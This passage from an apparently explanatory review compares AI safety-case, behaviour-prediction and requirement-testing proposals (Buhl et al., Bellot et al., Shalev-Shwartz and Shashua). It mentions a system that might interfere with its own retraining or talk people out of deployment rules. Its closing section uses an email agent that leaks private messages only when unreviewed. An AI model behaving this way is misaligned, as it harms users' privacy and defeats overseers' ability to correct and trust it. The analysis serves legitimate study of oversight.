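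Buhl and colleagues judge the overall argument "not strong with current techniques" and write that claims 3 and 4 both fail in high-stakes settings. In a forum reply, one of them calls claim 4 the weakest part, because the system might interfere with its own retraining or persuade people to abandon the deployment rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), written by specialists in conventional safety engineering, finds significant limitations in the alignment community's wider work on safety cases.

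### Predicting behaviour from an assumed world model

Continued training corrects a model after its situation has changed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict before the change. They assume that the model behaves as if it used a causal model of the world to choose the action with the highest expected utility. They also assume that it is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each action in the training environment are correct. Successful training makes the second assumption more plausible.

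The main example is an AI that chooses between treatments A and B for a disease. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which naturally have good blood pressure.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no | yes |
| 2 | poor | no | yes |
| 3 | poor | yes | no |
| 4 | good | yes | yes |
| 5 | poor | no | no |

In training, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI learns to prefer B. Now suppose it has to treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. Among them B succeeds every time and A half the time, which gives B a lead of 0.2 in the overall success rate. For the other 60%, the training data don't show how either treatment works once their blood pressure is good. In the extreme cases, B could work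 for all of them and A for none, or the reverse. B's overall lead therefore lies between

0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

Since the range includes zero, an observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match the training data exactly, so a perfectly competent AI could have learned either. In one, B would succeed for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%, while in the other, B would succeed for 40% and A for 80%.

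The prediction improves if the new situation was already common in training. If 80% of patients naturally had good blood pressure and B kept the same advantage among them, its overall lead would be at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The AI would then choose B in the new situation whatever it believed about the remaining patients. In this example, that holds when more than two thirds of patients naturally have good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the data don't meet their general condition for ruling out a decision, some world model consistent with the data makes that decision optimal. Training in several environments narrows the range.

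The bounds contain no information when the AI learns that part of its environment has changed but neither it nor the observer knows how. B's lead could then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the AI did in training. Smaller uncertainties also widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues allow the AI's beliefs to differ from the truth by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the lower limit on B's lead falls from −0.4 to about −0.55.

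The most important assumption here is that the observer knows the AI's utility. Suppose the AI instead pursues a proxy goal, and that whenever a patient recovers, it counts this as a success with probability at least α. In training, B succeeds in patients with good blood pressure for 40% of all patients, so B's lead by the AI's own standard is then at least

0.4α − 1

For α = 0.9 this is −0.64, and for α = 0 it is −1, the lowest possible value. No combination of α and success rate can raise this type of bound above zero, because it subtracts 1 from a product of two numbers that are at most 1. An AI that counted every outcome as a success would meet the assumption perfectly and have no reason to prefer either treatment.

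To rule out a choice, we therefore also need to know something about how the AI classifies failures. In the version with 80% of patients, suppose it classifies at least 90% of recoveries and at most 10% of failures as successes. Then B leads by at least 0.08, which is enough to rule out A. A high training score does not establish these percentages.

Checking the other assumptions isn't easy either. The observer needs data about every possible decision, including those the model avoids. Bellot and colleagues suggest that early exploration could provide the data, but RL algorithms that commit quickly to one action may hardly try the others. Good performance in training also doesn't show that a model will choose rationally elsewhere.

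Some of a model's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour in training, even if all the assumptions hold. Under one definition of fairness, a model regards a decision as fair if it expects that the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the possible values of the expected difference always span a range of width 1, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1. So behaviour in training can never show that a model regards its decisions as even approximately fair in this sense.

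### Many requirements instead of one objective

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) start from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of how many examples a learner needs to do well on new examples from the same source. They propose to treat alignment similarly, by asking whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets requirements it has not encountered. Their approach avoids assumptions about what a model believes.

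Take a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Predicting ordinary driving slightly better could lower its average loss even if it became worse at avoiding rare hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would give hazards a requirement of their own. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. The aim is to find a model h that minimises

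P(average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ)

where the probability is over requirements drawn from some larger population. Once a model meets a requirement, doing even better on it earns no credit, so smooth ordinary driving cannot make up for collisions.

Their most practical result is a test for a finished model. Draw requirements at random, try the model on fresh examples of each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Let γ be the size of violation that matters. If the true loss exceeds the threshold by more than γ, then (log 2)/(2γ²) examples are enough to detect this at least half the time. If more than a share ε of requirements have such violations, each randomly drawn requirement therefore exposes the model with a probability of at least ε/2. The chance that it passes n of them is at most

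(1 − ε/2)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nε/2)

For losses between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the test uses 139 examples for each of 600 requirements. A model that seriously violates more than 1% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing.

This theorem needs no assumption about how training went or whether it converged, but it requires the developers to fix the model before they draw the test requirements. If they tested 20 bad models in turn, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. The test can also reject good models, since a model whose loss is exactly at a threshold may fail by chance. The same kind of inequality guarantees a 95% chance of passing all 600 requirements only if a model's loss is at least about 0.18 below every threshold.

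Estimating how much worse a model does on the whole population than on its training requirements takes more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure this gap using the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds each threshold. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 fresh requirements and 70,000 examples to estimate the gap within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With a refined method, the number of examples grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, where ε is now the permitted error. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

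They also prove a theorem about training, which repeatedly trains a model while giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models failed. It returns an ensemble that picks one of these models at random for each task. With high probability, the ensemble meets every training requirement on average, under two strong assumptions:

- Some model meets almost every requirement in the population with a common amount of slack.
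- For every weighting that comes up, training finds a model whose weighted average loss is close to the lowest possible.

The theorem thus assumes near-global convergence, which nobody has proved for ordinary neural networks. It can also require a great deal of computation. With 100 requirements, a net slack of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula gives about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. The guarantee is for the average over the ensemble, so some of these models can fail a requirement completely.

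Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the training requirements extends to new ones. The test can measure whether it did for a particular model, but no theorem yet predicts it for large networks. They also leave open how to choose a population of requirements that captures what people want. They suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. The weights also matter, because a model certified at the 1% level can still violate its most important requirement every time if that requirement has a weight of less than 1%.

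### An error rate, a range of behaviour or an objective

The email agent from the previous section, which forwards private messages only when nobody reviews its traffic, shows how the three guarantees differ.

| Proposal | What it would certify | Possible conclusion about the email agent | Why the conclusion could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | an error rate | at most a share ε of its actions disclose a message | judges cannot recognise some disclosures |
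| Bellot and colleagues | a range of behaviour | it would not choose to disclose messages in a specified new situation | it has a different utility from the one assumed |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | a share of requirements | it seriously violates at most 1% of them | the test situations all look like reviews |

None of these conclusions identifies the agent's objective. Buhl and colleagues treat the system as if it had the worst possible goals and limit what it can do with its remaining errors. Bellot and colleagues need the utility, or at least its relation to the observed score, as an input. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the requirements to stand in for what people want, and a model can meet them for any reason. An agent that kept messages private only because it expected reviews could pass under all three proposals if reviews were always possible.

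Buhl and colleagues suggest combining several independent arguments in one safety case, because each may be flawed. If three arguments each had a 20% chance of being wrong and failed independently, all three would be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But all three proposals depend on people being able to recognise bad outcomes, whether as judges, in the observed utility or in the choice of requirements. If the same blind spot caused every failure, the chance that all three were wrong would be 20%.
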